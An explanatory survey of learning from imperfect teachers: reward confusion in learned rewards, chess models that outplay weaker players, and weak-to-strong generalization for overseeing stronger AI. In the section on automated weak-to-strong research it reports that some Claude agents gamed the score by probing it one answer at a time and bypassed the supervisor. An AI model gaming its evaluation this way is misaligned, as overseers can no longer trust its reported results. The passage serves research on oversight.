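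*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion and relates it to a failure that can occur even when the reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always on the right during training, so a program can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin.

### Possible remedies

T-REX's successes show that a learned reward need not fail in this way. Brown and colleagues also tested their rewards on runs much better than any demonstration, which is harder than ranking familiar runs, and in five of the eight games the predicted scores followed the true ones closely. But the better runs came from programs trained on the true score, so they would not include oddities like the spinning arm, which appear only when a program maximises the learned reward. The test also did not reliably predict how well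 T-REX would play, since it gave poor results for Q*bert, where T-REX far outscored its demonstrations.

Removing irrelevant inputs, namely joint angles and speeds, from the reward network led to far better behaviour on the reaching task. Removing inputs did not fix the feeding task, because the network had misused the position of the spoon, which it needed. For scratching, neither more data nor a larger network was enough, but performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input that indicated whether the robot had successfully scratched the itch. Adding that input requires someone to define a successful scratch, which is much of what the program was supposed to learn.

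Another idea is to penalise the learner for straying from the behaviour in the training data. Tien and colleagues tried one such penalty, but performance got even worse because the program learned to exploit the penalty too. They thought other versions might work. However, a strict penalty would limit how far the learner could improve on its demonstrations, since better behaviour may look quite different from the demonstrator's.

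Focused satisficing makes it harder to trade one goal for another. Shah and colleagues found that T-REX balanced a pole on a moving cart almost perfectly but moved the cart sideways much more than the demonstrations had. Focused satisficing, their own method, penalises sideways movement beyond that in the demonstrations, however well the program balances the pole. It cannot protect anything missing from its list of penalised measures.

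The most direct remedy is to show people what the learner does and ask them to compare it with other behaviour. Anyone who saw the spoon go behind the patient's head would rank that run last, and the next version of the reward would reflect that. Tien and colleagues recommended collecting such comparisons, though they had explored the method only briefly. It takes more work than ranking a dozen recordings. An earlier system that combined Atari demonstrations with comparisons during training used about 3,400 comparisons per game, while T-REX used 66. The earlier system beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games, but its demonstrations were far better than T-REX's and therefore much harder to beat.

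## AI models trained on weaker players and weaker labellers

The programs that inferred a demonstrator's goal had to practise before they could outdo the demonstrations. *Transcendence* reported chess models that outplayed their human teachers without practising. The researchers trained each model only on games by players rated below a certain cap. The games came from Lichess, a chess website where people played about a billion games between January and October 2023.

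The model, ChessFormer, received each game as a string of text and learned to predict what came next. Nobody gave it the rules of chess, a view of the board or the players' ratings. The researchers measured its strength in 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. It lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

| Highest-rated player in the training data | Model's rating | Better than every player it learned from? |
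|---|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1450 to 1500 | Yes |
| 1300 | About 1500 | Yes |
| 1500 | Not above the cap | No |

A player rated 450 points above an opponent can expect to score about 93 per cent of the available points in their games, so the first model was far better than anyone in its training data. The human baseline is fairer than in most of the robot experiments because players earn their ratings in games they are trying to win, on the interface they normally use. One weakness is that ChessFormer's rating comes from games against a computer program. The researchers had calibrated that program's rating against bots that imitate human players, not against people.

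A rating of 1500 is still modest. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model that follows instructions about playing style. In a 200-game match against the ChessFormer trained on players rated up to 1500, the newer model won 163 games, drew 30 and lost 7, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 363 points. The paper notes that a large gap was to be expected, given ChessFormer's training data.

### The most probable move as a majority vote

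For any position, ChessFormer gives each possible move a probability. It can pick moves at random in proportion to these probabilities, which reproduces the players' mixture of good moves and blunders. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities, usually by raising each one to the power 1/temperature and rescaling them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, three moves with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent change to 78, 20 and 2 per cent. ChessFormer outplayed its teachers only at low temperatures. At 0.001, the lowest the researchers used, it almost always plays the most probable move.

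Playing the most probable move amounts to a vote among the players. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two players face the same position and each usually blunders, but in different ways:

| | Good move | Blunder A | Blunder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Second player | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Model that copies both | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Same model, choosing the most probable move | 100% | 0% | 0% |

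The copy gives the good move the highest probability, although neither player usually finds it. If both players preferred blunder A, the copy would give it a probability of 60 per cent, and a model that chose the most probable move would blunder every time, more often than either player does. Low temperature therefore removes errors that differ between players but amplifies errors that most of them share.

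To find the source of the improvement, the researchers analysed 100 games played by the model with the cap of 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain was concentrated in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders. At the lower temperature, the model found the best move 30 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent.

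The researchers suggested that the model with the cap of 1500 failed because the players it was trained on made moves that were too alike. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 also lacks knowledge that a player rated 2000 has. A vote among many players rated 1500 would not supply that knowledge. Moves did vary less in the data sets with higher caps, but the researchers could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle game. Another possible explanation is that a network of this size that cannot see the board stops improving at about 1500, since all the models ended up near that rating.

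A smaller experiment tested the effect of variety more directly. Five artificial labellers sorted data into ten classes, each using its own randomly distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their answers beat the best labeller when the distortions varied enough and the temperature was low. The researchers cautioned that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

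### Experts who know different things

In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers simulated experts who wrote short texts about fictional people and places. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, a model trained on their texts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly.

The right answer can get the most votes even when most experts are wrong, because the experts' errors were independent. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 scatter their answers over many wrong ones. If those 80 shared one misconception, their wrong answer would win by 80 votes to 20. Abreu and colleagues acknowledged that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

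A model can also benefit if people write mostly about what they know. For two experts, a and b, the model can beat both only if this condition holds:

average of [(a's score − b's score) × (a's share of the data − b's share)] > 0

The condition is that, on average across all the test questions, whoever is better at a question supplies more of the data about it. A lawyer who writes about law and a cryptographer who writes about codes meet this condition, but they would not if each wrote mainly about the other's subject. The robot-learning method similarly gave more weight to different demonstrators in different situations, but here the weighting comes from the experts' own choice of subject.

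The third possibility is that a model combines facts from different experts. If one expert knows which town a woman was born in and another knows which country the town is in, a model could work out her country of birth even though neither expert can. Abreu and colleagues concluded that a model can outperform its sources in any of these ways only if the experts differ enough from one another.

### One weak supervisor and a stronger student

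ChessFormer had a great many weak teachers. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when a model has only one. Companies train chatbots partly by having people judge their answers, which works as long as the judges can tell good answers from bad. The researchers wanted to know what would happen once models wrote, for example, a million lines of code that nobody could reliably check. They had no such model, so they used a small model in place of the human judge:

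1. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to a task. It then labelled new examples, with some mistakes.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. Its score is called the strong ceiling.

Both models had already learned from large amounts of text, a stage called pre-training. The researchers scored the result by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

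PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student reaches 72 per cent, and the ceiling (the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels) is 80 per cent, the PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 0, and one that reached the ceiling would score 1. The PGR does not reflect the size of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. A student that reaches 79.2 per cent, with a supervisor at 78 and a ceiling of 80, also has a PGR of 0.6, but a gain that small could easily be due to chance.

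Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the amount recovered depended heavily on the task:

| Task | PGR after ordinary training | Effect of the best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests, on subjects such as common sense and ethics | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Up from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
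| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and up to more than 0.4 when the two models were closer in size | Higher, especially for larger students |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Up by about 0.1 to 0.2 |

The poor result on the last task matters most for the researchers' question, because companies use such predictions as the reward when they train chatbots, much as the robot researchers used rewards learned from ranked demonstrations. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human judgements would probably work poorly for models that surpass people.

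Each improvement in the table helped mainly with one kind of task. For the language tests, the researchers rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers even when the supervisor's labels disagreed. This slightly harmed smaller students, which presumably had less knowledge to be confident about. For chess, the supervisor trained a somewhat larger model, which trained a larger one, and so on up to the student. This helped little with language and not at all with preferences. For preferences, the student first learned to predict the text of the chatbot answers, without labels showing which ones people liked.

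### When the student copies the supervisor's errors

A student can outperform a single supervisor if the supervisor's errors follow no pattern the student can easily learn. Suppose a supervisor marks sums as right or wrong and gets a random 20 per cent of the marks wrong. Correct arithmetic still agrees with 80 per cent of the marks, more than any other simple rule does. A student that learned arithmetic in pre-training is likely to settle on that rule. But if the supervisor approves every sum with a round answer, the rule "round answers are right" fits its marks on those sums better than arithmetic does, and the student may learn that instead.

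Burns and colleagues argued that the supervisor only needs to draw out what the strong student model already knows, rather than teach it a new skill. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this idea mathematically, assuming the strong model starts out knowing the features that matter for the task.

Burns and colleagues warned that the student may instead learn to predict what the supervisor would say, errors included. They found signs of this in their own results, where students trained in the ordinary way often agreed with their supervisors on more questions than the supervisors got right. If a supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time and the student agrees with it 75 per cent of the time, the two must give the same wrong answer on at least 15 per cent of the questions.

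Large students often improved at first and then got worse as training continued. Stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 0.15 on the language tests, but finding that point required the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, and rewarding confidence reduced the copying further.

More labels can therefore make the student worse. In a small experiment in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), the student did about as well as its teacher with 75 labelled examples and better with 2,000. With 20,000, it improved at first and then got worse as training continued. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments with language models in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage. For the helicopter, extra flights could stop improving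 the learned trajectory, but they would not bring back the pilot's random errors.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a setting in which both the supervisor's labels and the student's earlier knowledge are biased, and concludes that no mixture of the two will generally approach the truth, however much data there is.

### Replications and new methods up to 2026

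EleutherAI, a research group that works on openly available models, repeated the basic experiment with different models and found that students consistently outperformed their supervisors on 21 language data sets. Its attempts to improve the method mostly failed. Only a version of the reward for confidence showed signs of helping consistently.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that, across 12 pairs of models and 15 data sets, students improved more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. This fits the idea that the two models can make up for each other's gaps. It also means a supervisor's usefulness depends on more than its accuracy, and *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) likewise proposes choosing supervisors by what the student inherits from them.

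The highest reported PGR comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a test of chatbot preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. After 800 combined hours, their best method reached 0.97.

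One of the methods closely resembles the way the Stanford team inferred the pilot's intended path. It treats the correct label as hidden and the supervisor's label as a distorted version of it. It estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong from the supervisor's confidence and the student's predictions. It then corrects the labels, trains the student on them, and uses the improved student to estimate the supervisor's errors again. It reached a PGR of 0.78.

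These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the search depended on correct labels. Claude could submit answers as often as it liked and receive a PGR each time, and calculating a PGR requires the correct labels. Some copies of Claude exploited this by changing one answer at a time to see whether the score rose. Others bypassed the supervisor, for instance by running code to find out whether it worked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

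Tests on other tasks gave mixed results. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. The label-correcting method improved the score of a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, by half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had not elicited the larger model's knowledge well enough, since they had tried only one simple method of doing so.

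### How far the robot results carry over

Errors that vary tend to cancel out for both the robots and the language models. Pre-training may also make a language model less likely to give some wrong answers, much as the dynamics model ruled out paths that no helicopter could fly. But pre-training is much less dependable than physics, because a language model can learn common misconceptions from its training text.

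The comparison is weakest for errors that recur across the demonstrations or labels. The Stanford researchers could reduce the pilot's recurring errors because they knew what he was trying to do, and he could recognise a better flip without being able to fly it. The chess researchers had Stockfish and game results, and Burns and colleagues had the correct labels. A person supervising a model that knows more than they do may have nothing comparable.

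Suppose a supervisor labels 100 two-choice questions and gets 60 right, and the student gives a different answer on 20 of the 100. If the student is right on 16 of those 20, it scores 60 + 16 − 4 = 72. If it is right on only 4, it scores 60 + 4 − 16 = 48. The supervisor sees 20 disagreements in both cases, so without another way to check the answers, it cannot tell whether the student is more or less accurate than it is.

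This objection is weaker when people can test a result they could not have produced, for example by timing a race or running tests on a program. Burns and colleagues were more concerned about questions such as whether a very long program is safe to run or does what the user wanted, which a few tests may not settle.

Adding other AI models as judges would help most if their mistakes were independent, but their mistakes are often correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models forecasting 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8 per cent at a correlation of 0.77, compared with 32 per cent at 0.2. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models and models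 from the same developer were more likely to make the same mistakes.

AI judges also favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had a large model from the Qwen family mark the answers of a smaller Qwen model and a more capable model from another family, Llama. The large model judged 71 per cent of the smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of the Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

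Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic about human supervisors. Language models learn from human writing, so human errors may be much easier for them to imitate than a small model's errors. ChessFormer, for example, readily learned its players' blunders and reproduced them at normal temperature. The student may also have seen people solve similar tasks in its pre-training text, which would not be true of abilities that no person has. The researchers proposed testing whether the results hold with human supervisors, for example by having third-graders label the training data for the strongest models.
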